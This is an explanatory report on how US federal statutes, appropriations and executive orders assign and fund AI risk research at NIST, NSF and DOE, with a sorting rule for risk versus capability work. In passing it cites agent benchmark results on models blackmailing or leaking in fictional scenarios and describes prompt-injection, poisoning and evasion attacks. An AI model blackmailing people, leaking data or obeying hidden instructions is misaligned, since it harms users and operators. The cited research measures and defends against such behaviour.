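# AI Risk Research in United States Federal Law: What Congress Assigns, Funds and Checks

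## How Congress assigns research to federal agencies

United States federal law directs several science and defense agencies to conduct or fund research on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of this research is on how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent this. Other research aims to make the systems more capable or to apply them in science, industry and the military. No single law covers the field. Saturno (2023) writes in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, that most agencies operate under "a patchwork of authorizing statutes". Congress funds the research through separate laws it passes each year.

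### The agencies and the laws

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) makes research grants and is a primary source of federal money for university research outside medicine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The Department of Energy (DOE) runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for research on new military technology. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates research policy across these agencies.

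The main AI research statute is the National AI Initiative Act, enacted on January 1, 2021. It set up a government-wide program and gave NIST, NSF and DOE their own research duties. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided money for semiconductor factories and planned a large expansion of research at the same three agencies, but left the funding for that expansion to later appropriations acts. Each year Congress also passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Department of Defense and often includes unrelated bills. The National AI Initiative Act became law as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2021. (The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends.) Annual appropriations acts supply the money. One covers NIST, NSF and OSTP, another covers DOE, and a third covers the defense agencies.

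### Authority and money

Congress assigns work to agencies and funds it in two steps. An authorization creates or continues an agency or program and sets out what it may or must do. An appropriation lets the agency commit and spend money from the Treasury, usually for a set period. The Constitution requires only the appropriation. In 1837 the House adopted a rule that an authorization should come first, and the Senate adopted one in 1850. A member can object on the floor to an appropriation that lacks an authorization, but the House can waive the rule. An unauthorized appropriation that becomes law is as valid as any other.

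Many authorizations name a sum that is "authorized to be appropriated". This sum acts as a ceiling while the chambers debate the spending bill, but it provides no money. Congress may appropriate less, or nothing, even where the authorization reads "not less than". A program can also continue after its authorization expires. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, found that $461 billion of appropriations for 2022 was associated with 422 expired authorizations. The National AI Initiative Act authorizes sums only through fiscal year 2025, but Congress can still fund its programs after that.

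Congress can also assign work in a statute without specifying an amount of money. Saturno cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, for the view that such a statute is sufficient authority for a later appropriation. If the appropriation never comes, the agency is still required to do the work, though it may lack the means, and it cannot use money that Congress provided for something else. How much this limits the agency depends on how broadly Congress wrote its appropriation. An agency with a general research account can probably absorb a new topic, but one that needs new staff may have to wait.

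Authorizations can be permanent, but most appropriations are short-lived. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Regular Appropriations Acts* that an agency has until September 30 to commit the money unless the act expressly allows longer. After that date, the agency can use the account to pay for commitments it has already made, but not to make new ones.

Congress often misses its October 1 deadline. It can then pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies for weeks or months. Agencies with neither a regular appropriation nor a stopgap must stop operating. Some continuing resolutions last the whole year. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 of these since fiscal year 1977, and Congress passed one for fiscal year 2025. For fiscal year 2026, the stopgap became law on November 12, 2025, six weeks into the fiscal year, according to the legislation tracker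 Bill Sponsor (2025). The regular act for NIST, NSF and DOE followed on January 23, 2026.

### Report language, executive orders and unpassed bills

The committees that write appropriations bills also write accompanying reports, and an explanatory statement usually accompanies the final version. This report language contains much of the detail, such as how an agency should divide an account and what it should later tell the committees. It does not bind agencies as the act does, but it affects how they commit their money, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Appropriations Report Language* (2021). Agencies have a practical reason to comply because the same committees write next year's bill.

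Congress can turn report language into law by referring to it in the act. For fiscal year 2024, it ordered that DOE's amounts "shall be expended" on the programs in a table inside the explanatory statement, which gave the table legal force (GAO quotes the provision in a legal decision). Section 4 of the January 2026 appropriations act that funds NIST, NSF and DOE is a more routine provision with a smaller effect. For the allocation of funds, it gives the explanatory statement the same effect as the joint statement of a House-Senate conference committee, which is itself report language. A dollar line in a table may therefore be law while the instructions beside it remain a request. The Congressional Research Service (2015) observed that continuing resolutions that simply extend earlier funding by a formula come with no report language, even when they run for a full year.

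Presidents also direct agencies through executive orders. They can use an order to direct how an agency uses authority it already has, but not to appropriate money. Under House precedent, an order does not count as an authorization unless it derives from a statute. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which the U.S. Code reprints in its chapter on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, directed agencies to follow its principles "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". President Trump revoked it in January 2025 without a vote in Congress. A statutory duty is harder to remove because it lasts until Congress changes it or it reaches an end date in its own text.

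A bill has no force until it becomes law, however many votes it has won. Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill still pending at the end lapses, so its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so bills still pending in early December 2026 had about a month left to become law.

### A checklist for reading a clause

Clauses on the same subject can differ greatly in force, often because of a word or two. The National AI Initiative Act has examples of nearly every kind. Its full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under the entry *National AI Initiative Act* (2021).

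The verb in a statute determines whether an agency must act. NIST "shall" support the development of technical standards that promote trustworthy AI, the statutes' umbrella term for qualities such as safety, security, robustness, explainability and privacy. But the NIST director "may" support measurement research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, and could omit that research entirely without breaching the clause. A "sense of Congress" is weaker still, because it only records an opinion and requires nothing. In one, Congress said that attention to ethical and safety risks in the design and review of research "may help mitigate potential harms before they happen".

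The object of the verb matters as much as the verb itself. Congress gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and listed what it had to contain, so anyone can check whether the framework exists and what is in it. DOE "shall" fund research on topics that include seven listed areas, the last of which is trustworthy AI. This duty is firm but hard to check because Congress set no amount for any topic. One small grant on trustworthy AI might satisfy the clause while nearly all the money went to faster hardware and better simulations.

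Some duties also depend on funding. NSF must set up a program of AI research institutes "subject to the availability of funds appropriated for this purpose", so it has no duty to do so in a year when Congress provides no money for it. Other duties have an end date, and the Initiative as a whole terminates at the start of 2031, ten years after enactment. Some also come with a reporting requirement. A committee of the agencies involved must send Congress a yearly summary of AI spending, which gives outsiders at least one regular chance to see what the agencies did.

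These differences reduce to five questions.

| Question | Stronger wording | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| What is the verb? | "Shall" | "May", or a "sense of Congress" |
| What must the agency do? | Deliver a named product with stated contents | Support research on a list of topics |
| By when, and until when? | A fixed deadline; no end date | No deadline; an early end date |
| What does the clause provide on money? | A funding ceiling for years still to come | No sum, an expired ceiling, or a duty that depends on available funds |
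| Must the agency report? | Yes, to named committees by a date | No |

Even the best answer on money is only permission to appropriate. Whether Congress paid is a matter for the appropriations acts.

### A worked example: the deepfake research law of 2020

The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020) is three pages long, which makes it a convenient example. A generative adversarial network is a pair of AI programs trained against each other. One produces fake images, video or sound, the other learns to detect them, and both improve. In 2020 this was the best-known way to make deepfakes, which realistically show people doing or saying things they never did. The Act's research duties also cover other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content, so they still apply now that most image generators work differently.

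NSF "shall support" competitively awarded research on manipulated or synthesized content and on the authenticity of information. This research "may include" tools for detecting fakes, technical marks such as watermarks, studies of how people engage with false content, work on public awareness, and awards coordinated with other agencies, including DARPA. NSF must therefore fund something in this area, but Congress left the choice of topic and the number of grants to the agency.

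NIST's duty is somewhat narrower. It "shall support" research on the measurements and standards that developers need to build tools for examining synthetic content. It must also consult companies, universities and the public, and "consider the feasibility" of a continuing effort with industry to write voluntary standards. Congress did not require NIST to start that effort or to publish a standard.

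The law sets a deadline for only one task, a joint report that the directors of NSF and NIST had to send to four congressional panels within a year, by December 23, 2021. Two of the four were the appropriations subcommittees that handle both agencies' budgets, a sensible choice because the law provided no money of its own. The report had to cover whether research partnerships with private companies were feasible and what policies might help, but not what the agencies had funded or discovered. Congress did not require the directors to publish it, so the absence of a public copy would not show that they missed the deadline. The research duties have no end date, and the law requires no later report on them.

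The answer on funding is the weakest in the table because Congress named no sum. In its cost estimate, included in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's report on the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), CBO expected no significant cost at NSF because NSF was already doing the required work through its existing grant programs. CBO expected NIST to need ten more employees, at an average of $175,000 a year each through 2023. Including the joint report, the whole law would cost $6 million over 2020–2025, if Congress appropriated the money. The firm "shall" addressed to NSF therefore led to little new research at the start, but it meant NSF could no longer drop the subject altogether without breaking the law.

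The bill also nearly expired before becoming law. The House passed its own version in December 2019, but that version stalled in the Senate. The bill-tracking service LegiScan lists it as dead in its entry for the *IOGAN Act* (2019). The Senate passed a separate version on November 18, 2020, and the House agreed to it on December 8, less than four weeks before the 116th Congress ended.

Congress took different approaches to deepfakes in its defense acts. The act for fiscal year 2020 authorized the director of national intelligence to award up to $5 million in prizes for automatic deepfake detection, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The 2020 research law has no such limit. The defense act for fiscal year 2021 required an intelligence assessment of the threat that deepfakes pose to service members and their families.

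Agencies can also take up such research without a statute on the subject. DARPA was already funding deepfake detection through its Media Forensics program before the 2020 law passed, and it later started a second program, Semantic Forensics. The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023) reports that DARPA requested $18 million for Semantic Forensics for fiscal year 2024. That one-year request is three times what CBO expected the 2020 law to cost NSF and NIST over six years.

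## Telling risk research from capability research

Under the deepfake law, NSF and NIST support research on countering a harm that AI systems cause, so few people would dispute that it concerns risk. Most research duties are harder to classify. If Congress tells an agency to make AI "robust" or "reliable", the agency might fund work that prevents accidents, work that improves product performance, or work that does both. The National AI Initiative Act does not separate these kinds of work, so anyone measuring how much of the research concerns risk has to separate them first.

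### Definitions and a sorting rule

Risk assessment research finds, measures or forecasts how an AI system can fail or cause harm, for example by testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. Risk mitigation research develops methods that make such failure or harm less likely or less severe, such as training the chatbot to refuse. Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things better or more cheaply. It includes work on faster chips, better training methods and new uses of AI in science.

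Three questions help to sort a duty that Congress has written into law:

1. What purpose does the text give for the work?
2. What would the agency or its grantees produce?
3. Who could use that product as delivered, and for what?

This report provisionally classifies a research duty by its stated purpose. What the research would produce can change that classification, because a drafter can call almost any project "safe." If Congress promised safer AI in a clause that funded only faster processors, the clause would still assign capability research.

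The third question determines whether a duty is classed as "both". A duty belongs in this class if people who want to limit harm and developers who want stronger systems could each use its product as delivered. A remote benefit to developers is not enough, because almost any finding about AI might eventually help someone build a better system. For example, a news organization could use a deepfake detector as delivered, while a forger would need a separate project to train an image generator against it. Research on detectors therefore counts as mitigation.

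Congress often lists several topics in one clause. This report classifies each topic separately and does not label the whole clause "both." Some clauses name a topic but no product, such as the one requiring DOE to fund research on trustworthy AI. These duties can't be classified until the agency publishes a call for proposals or makes awards. Other duties, such as training teachers, fit none of the classes.

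### Hard cases

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from its training data or when someone tries to trick it. Research on resisting deliberate attacks is mitigation. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how AI safety tests relate to general ability, cites methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable. Research on handling unfamiliar conditions is usually "both". For example, a driverless car that can handle snow will crash less often, and its maker can sell it in more places.

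Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings to explain its outputs. An auditor could use the resulting tools to look for hidden bias, and a developer could use them to learn why the model is bad at arithmetic. Interpretability research therefore normally counts as "both". It counts as risk assessment instead if Congress specifies a tool for detecting one kind of failure, such as a model deceiving its users.

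A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a method of scoring. It can warn the public about a weakness, but developers can train their models to score well on it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that benchmarks have historically been associated with maximizing capability and argues that safety tests need a different approach. A public benchmark of general skill is capability research, while one that counts harmful outputs is risk assessment. A public test of how well models find software flaws is "both", because it warns of hacking and gives developers a target. If the agency keeps the tasks secret and publishes only the results, the test becomes risk assessment, because developers cannot train on the tasks.

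Cyber defense can mean protecting computers from attackers who use AI, which is mitigation because it reduces a harm from AI. It can also mean building AI that finds and repairs flaws in ordinary software. That is capability research unless its stated purpose is to counter AI-assisted attacks, in which case it is "both". President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, combines these aims in a single sentence of policy, which directs agencies to help "harden" government and private systems against external threats and to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities". The rule treats the two parts of that sentence separately, and the hardening counts as mitigation only where the threats involve AI.

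An agency that tests a foreign model, such as one from a Chinese company, for security flaws or obedience to malicious instructions is assessing risk. Measuring how far the model trails American models may inform trade policy, but it does not expose a failure or make any system more capable. Such a comparison is neither risk research nor capability research unless the agency uses it to forecast harm.

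AI can also protect people from dangers it doesn't cause, for example by forecasting storms. Building the forecasting system is capability research, even if it saves many lives, because the danger comes from the weather. Checking whether the system fails in rare kinds of storm would be risk assessment. The distinction affects any count of federal research, because the chapter of the U.S. Code that contains the National AI Initiative Act also covers an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and a veterans' health initiative at DOE. A keyword search for "health" or "safety" could count such work as research on AI risk.

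### The safetywashing argument

The sorting rule assumes that safety and capability can be separated, at least in most cases. Ren and colleagues questioned how often this is true. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a system's other properties. They contrasted this with "differential safety progress", technical improvements that benefit safety disproportionately. They observed that people can easily tell a gain in speed from a gain in security in ordinary computing, but that safety and capability are intertwined in AI. A more capable system causes fewer random accidents but could do more harm if someone misused it.

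They tested the idea on 26 chat models. They collected each model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model *i* is

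(B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and the score on each safety benchmark. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 100% if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Two of the benchmarks tested alignment, meaning how well AI systems follow their operators' goals. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, had a 62.1% correlation. Each had almost the same correlation with the amount of computing used in training. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so both alignment tests look much like ordinary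 capability tests. A company could train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on alignment. Ren and colleagues recommended that the makers of safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability.

These two results apply to a narrow kind of alignment. Both tests measure whether people like a model's answers, and people tend to like competent answers. Neither measures dangerous behavior. A correlation across models also cannot show that a particular safety project makes models more capable, since the developers with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety. Ren and colleagues cautioned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The models they tested, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, date from 2024 or earlier.

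Work from 2026 gives a more mixed picture. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that greater capability can make a model less safe. GPT-5 writes better than GPT-2, but it may also help with weapon design in ways that GPT-2 could not. Its wider objection is that harm depends on users and circumstances, which a test of the model alone leaves out. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), concludes that capability and safety gains are only partly correlated. Training aimed at safe behavior reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict, which is evidence that differential safety progress is possible.

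In the most direct recent test, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models released in 2024–25 and compared the results with two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The link to capability depended on how the labels were scored. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe, had a correlation of only 0.16. A researcher could therefore use R-Judge to argue that safety scores track capability or that they don't.

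R-Judge's official score has another weakness. A program that labeled every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Another of the four, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest GPQA scores in the group, had the best AgentHarm safety score. It also had the worst specificity on R-Judge, recognizing only 4% of the safe records as safe. On a separate test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, the more knowledgeable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44.

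Some of these figures are unstable because Wang and colleagues had few models. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 in their first nine models and fell to 0.16 with 20. But a larger comparison also suggests that safety scores do not measure a single property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often disagreed, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

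Some safety measures mostly rise with capability, while others are unrelated to it or fall as it rises. This is a reason to classify a duty by what it produces instead of by whether it is labeled "safety". Research on matching users' preferences belongs in the "both" category, because better answers please users and make the model more useful. Research on making agents ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page belongs in the mitigation category.

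### The words in the statutes

The National AI Initiative Act defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives set by humans (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)). Such systems use machine and human inputs to perceive an environment, automatically analyze those perceptions to form models, and use the models to produce options for information or action. The definition has no threshold for size or capability, so it covers a simple program that scores loan applications as well as the most advanced chatbot. The Act separately defines machine learning as an application of AI in which systems learn and improve from data or experience without being explicitly programmed.

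The same section defines eleven terms, but not "risk", "safety", "security" or "trustworthy". Congress left part of the work of defining such terms to NIST, which had to include common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness in its voluntary risk framework.

President Biden's order of October 2023, since revoked, used the statutory definition of AI but added a narrower category, the "dual-use foundation model". This was a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were help with making weapons, powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The order also defined "red-teaming" as structured testing in which people look for flaws in a system, often by acting as attackers. These definitions describe a subject for risk research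 much more precisely than the Act does, but they no longer bind any agency. President Trump's order of January 2025 on AI policy, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), uses only the statutory definition.

The qualities listed under "trustworthy" vary between statutes. The U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence* section for NIST, which comes from the CHIPS and Science Act, calls for standards that promote "safe and trustworthy" systems. Its examples include accuracy, explainability, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety and security. The National AI Initiative Act's list for the risk framework omits accuracy and reliability but adds qualities such as transparency, fairness and interpretability. The difference matters for sorting risk research from capability research, because accuracy and reliability are the qualities closest to plain performance.

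The surrounding text in the CHIPS and Science Act also mixes capability and risk research. It says the NIST director "shall continue to support the development of artificial intelligence", which is a capability purpose. The list that follows includes measurement research for AI chips, also a capability topic, and then the standards for safe and trustworthy systems, which are risk work. A single label for the whole section would either miss the risk work or count the chip research as safety research.

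Congress uses "risk" and "safety" both in binding duties, such as the duty to produce the risk framework, and in the optional and advisory clauses described earlier. It uses "security" sometimes to mean the protection of an AI system and sometimes to mean national defense.

An agency could satisfy almost any of these words with quite different programs.

| Word | A program on AI risk | A program on capability |
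|---|---|---|
| Risk | Forecast how an AI system could cause harm | Use AI to predict floods or loan defaults |
| Safety | Test whether a model helps users make weapons | Build AI that prevents aircraft accidents |
| Security | Protect a model from theft or tampering | Build AI for military operations |
| Reliability | Measure how often a system fails in use | Cut errors so that a system can take on harder tasks |
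| Explainability | Help people contest an automated decision | Help developers find and fix weak performance |

A broadly worded statute can still apply as the technology changes, but it also lets an agency shift its research between risk and capability without breaking the law.

### Executive Order 14434

President Trump's Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025 and announced the new term at the United Nations on September 22. Under the policy paragraph quoted there, the executive branch is to use the new terms "to the maximum extent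 permitted by law" and "will not acknowledge" the old ones in any applicable setting.

The order covers letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, but agencies do not have to rewrite older ones. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) explains that the order uses the existing definition in section 9401(3), so "super intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the statute. Outside government, superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, but in a federal document it can now refer to the loan-scoring program.

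The renaming has no legal effect on research duties. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, and the president did not try to in this one. The law firm Wiley likewise concludes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order changes terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers, and that existing grants and contracts stay as they are. Any duty NIST had on September 28 to support standards for trustworthy AI still applied on September 30.

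In practice, the name change makes documents harder to find and compare. The federal working group that coordinates AI research across 32 agencies is now the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group. On its page at NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, the budget dashboard has the new name, but older notices still have "Artificial Intelligence" in their titles. Anyone tracing a program across 2026 has to search for both terms. NIST announced that it was also updating its communications. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal documents and meeting recordings to show that senior NASA officials pressed staff to speed up the change.

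The order could have more effect through a proposal it requested. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of OSTP, 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to send the president proposed legislative language defining super intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), an online tracker, still listed the proposal as pending on November 8, and no public version appears to have surfaced by early December.

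Only Congress could adopt the new definition. Wiley expects that any proposal might affect the National AI Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the authorizations for AI work at NIST, NSF and DOE. If Congress changed only the name, the duties would stay the same. If it limited the definition to highly capable systems, research on the failures of simpler ones, such as the loan-scoring program, could fall outside every duty that relies on that definition.

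## NIST: measurement, standards and the risk management framework

NIST's AI duties come mainly from two laws and range from developing a detailed framework for managing risk to researching how to measure computer chips. NIST cannot ban an AI system or fine its maker.

### NIST's duties, clause by clause

The National AI Initiative Act added a section on AI to the statute that governs NIST (15 U.S.C. 278h-1; current text in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). The CHIPS and Science Act added a second, shorter list in 2022 (42 U.S.C. 18937, in *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*). The table applies the sorting rule to both. It leaves out a clause that lets NIST sign contracts and another that sets funding ceilings.

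| Clause | Mandatory? | What NIST is to produce or do | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 278h-1(a)(1) | Yes | Frameworks, standards and methods for AI in general | Depends on the subject NIST picks |
| (a)(2) and (c) | Yes | A voluntary risk management framework | Assessment and mitigation |
| (a)(3) | Yes | Support for standards that promote trustworthy AI | Mitigation |
| (a)(4) | Yes | Support for standards for detecting bias | Assessment |
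| (b)(1) | No | Measurement research and best practices on nine topics | Mixed |
| (b)(2) | No | Data sets for AI research, development and use | Capability |
| (b)(3) | No | Support for institutes that study how to measure trustworthy AI | Assessment |
| (b)(4) | No | Work on voluntary industry standards | Depends on the standard |
| (d) | Yes | Participation in standards bodies, so that standards promote trustworthy AI | Mitigation |
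| (e) | Yes | Guidance on data sharing to advance AI research | Capability |
| (f) | Yes | Best practices for documenting training data | Both |
| (g) | No | Testbeds, including for studying failures and attacks | Assessment |
| 18937(1) | Yes | More staff and research infrastructure | None |
| 18937(2) | Yes | Measurement research for AI chips | Capability |
| 18937(3) | Yes | Support for standards for safe and trustworthy AI | Mitigation, but "both" for accuracy and reliability |
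| 18937(4) | Yes | A framework for managing AI risks | Assessment and mitigation |
| 18937(5) | Yes | Cybersecurity tools, encryption methods and best practices | Mitigation |

The nine research topics in subsection (b)(1) fall into different categories. Privacy, security and resistance to deliberate attacks are mitigation, while coping with "unexpected inputs" is "both". Chips, data management and the use of AI in other sciences are capability research. Audits and safety benchmarks are risk assessment, but a benchmark for accuracy counts as capability research because it measures general skill. Documentation of models and systems is risk assessment when it records limits and failures. The ninth topic is anything else the director considers critical to trustworthy AI. Because the whole list is optional, NIST could choose only the capability topics.

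Under the 2021 law, measurement research on AI chips and on safety and robustness was optional. The 2022 law made the chip research mandatory, but not the safety research. It does require NIST to support safety standards, which would be hard to do well without some measurement. The 2022 law also directs NIST to "carry out the activities" of the 2021 Act. That could be read as making every optional item mandatory, but this reading is hard to reconcile with another part of the 2022 law, which used the word "may" when it added testbeds to the older section.

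Congress set deadlines for only three products. NIST had until January 1, 2022, to write the data-sharing guidance and the best practices for documenting data, and until January 1, 2023, to write the risk framework. The 2022 list has no deadline, funding ceiling or reporting requirement.

Soon after the first law passed, Covington & Burling lawyers Tiedrich, Farchadi and Lauber (2021) distinguished between required and optional work in much the same way in *AI Update*. Congress had only authorized funding for NIST, about $391 million over five years, but they wrote that it had "appropriated" $400 million.

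Two other sections of the 2022 law give NIST AI work. One requires research to make AI-enabled cybersecurity more effective, for example by preparing data to train defensive systems, according to the U.S. Code. This is capability research under the sorting rule because the clause does not limit the work to attacks that use AI. The other requires NIST to test technologies that identify people by their faces or other physical traits and to publish the findings for a general audience. AGORA's *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act* (2022) summarizes the purpose as improving these technologies. The tests count as "both" because a critic could use the published error rates to oppose a system and its maker could use them to improve it.

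### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI risk management framework is the clearest example of Congress ordering a science agency to produce work on AI risk. The framework had to provide methods for developing trustworthy AI, assessing how trustworthy AI systems are and mitigating their risks. It also had to define terms such as safety, fairness and interpretability, include case studies, and avoid requiring any particular product.

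The Act required the director only to "work to develop" a framework within two years, not to finish one. NIST published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks after the two-year deadline. A separate section of the Act, reproduced by AGORA, required the director to seek input from universities, companies, governments and civil society groups, and from experts in social science, ethics and law. NIST asked for information in July 2021, held workshops and released two full drafts in 2022. More than 240 organizations sent comments.

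The framework treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It groups risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organization's rules and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting in which it will use a system, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response. NIST divided these into 72 more specific outcomes, such as having a way to switch a system off, but usually left organizations to choose how to achieve them.

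Suppose a bank wants to use a loan-scoring program bought from another company. Under "govern", the bank decides who is responsible for the program, who can switch it off and what the seller must disclose. These rules also apply to the bank's other AI systems, so it does much of this work before buying any particular one.

Under "map", the bank describes what the program is for, who will apply for loans, which laws apply and who could be hurt by a wrong score. It may learn that the seller trained the program on data from borrowers in another country. The bank could then drop the project before paying for any tests.

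Under "measure", the lender chooses tests and runs them. It might estimate how often the program rejects people who would have repaid, compare that rate across groups and check whether the scores stay accurate when interest rates rise. Under "manage", it ranks the problems and decides whether to fix, accept or insure against each one, or to abandon the program. It also plans how to monitor the program and handle complaints after launch.

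The tests might show that the program wrongly rejects 6% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 9% in another. The framework sets no maximum for the gap, so the bank has to choose its own limit, within whatever lending law allows. Two banks could follow all four functions, get the same figures and make opposite decisions.

The figures would also be hard to get. A bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it has to estimate the rate from similar borrowers or approve some low-scoring applicants as an experiment. The framework directs the bank to measure its errors but does not solve this problem.

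### The generative AI profile and the taxonomy of attacks

Version 1.0 of the framework came out two months after ChatGPT and applies to all kinds of AI. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, as President Biden's 2023 order had called for. The profile identifies twelve risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, leaks of personal data and "confabulation", meaning false statements presented with confidence. It suggests more than 200 actions to address them, each tied to the framework's four functions. President Trump later revoked the order, but NIST still has statutory authority to update the framework.

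NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in March 2025. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to cause an error, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data. Privacy attacks recover information about that data or about the model. The taxonomy also covers attacks on chatbots and agents, such as hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read. The taxonomy is risk assessment because it gives researchers common names for failures, which makes their results easier to compare. It also discusses defenses and their limits.

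A later law can give such a document legal force by citing it. A July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would define attacks on AI partly by reference to the 2025 taxonomy "or successor publication". If the bill passed, NIST could change what the legal definition covers by revising a technical report.

### The revision of the framework

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan proposed more than 90 federal actions, according to Legal 500's *United States Artificial Intelligence*. It set no deadline for the revision, and it is unclear how far NIST has got.

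The statute limits what NIST can remove from the framework. Version 1.0 encourages organizations to have diverse teams manage AI risk, but Congress did not ask for that advice, so NIST can delete it. Congress did require the framework to define fairness and bias, and it separately requires NIST to support standards for bias testing. NIST could reword its treatment of these subjects but could not drop them. It has more freedom to remove references to misinformation, which is not on the statute's list of terms. But the 2020 deepfake law requires NIST to support measurement research on synthetic content, whatever the framework covers.

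### Why measuring AI is a research problem

NIST can check a scale against a reference mass, but there is no reference object for "safe" or "trustworthy". Researchers first have to define the term and then show that their test measures it.

A test is valid if its score supports the conclusion people draw from it. The tasks have to represent the behavior of interest, and the score has to predict what the system does outside the test. The official score of R-Judge, an agent safety benchmark, is not valid in this sense because a program can do well by labeling every record unsafe. A test can also lose validity if its questions leak into training data.

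Even a valid test gives an uncertain result. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is approximately

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model gets 80% of 200 questions right, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 86%, so another model that scores 84% may be no better. The interval assumes that the 200 questions are a random sample of the questions that matter, which is rarely true of a benchmark.

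NIST has worked on both problems. In January 2026 it released draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. In February it published a report on the statistics of such tests. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Published scores often describe only accuracy on the fixed set, but buyers usually care about accuracy on the wider population, which is more uncertain. CAISI took part in this work.

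Another NIST program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), studies what happens when people use an AI system. It combines ordinary model tests with red-teaming and with trials in which people use the application roughly as they normally would. In late 2025, NIST reported on a pilot that used harmless tasks, such as discussing a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stood in for information that a system should protect, so NIST could try out its methods without handling anything dangerous. A chatbot that withholds spoilers may still give out instructions for a weapon, so someone would have to test whether performance on the harmless task predicts performance on the dangerous one.

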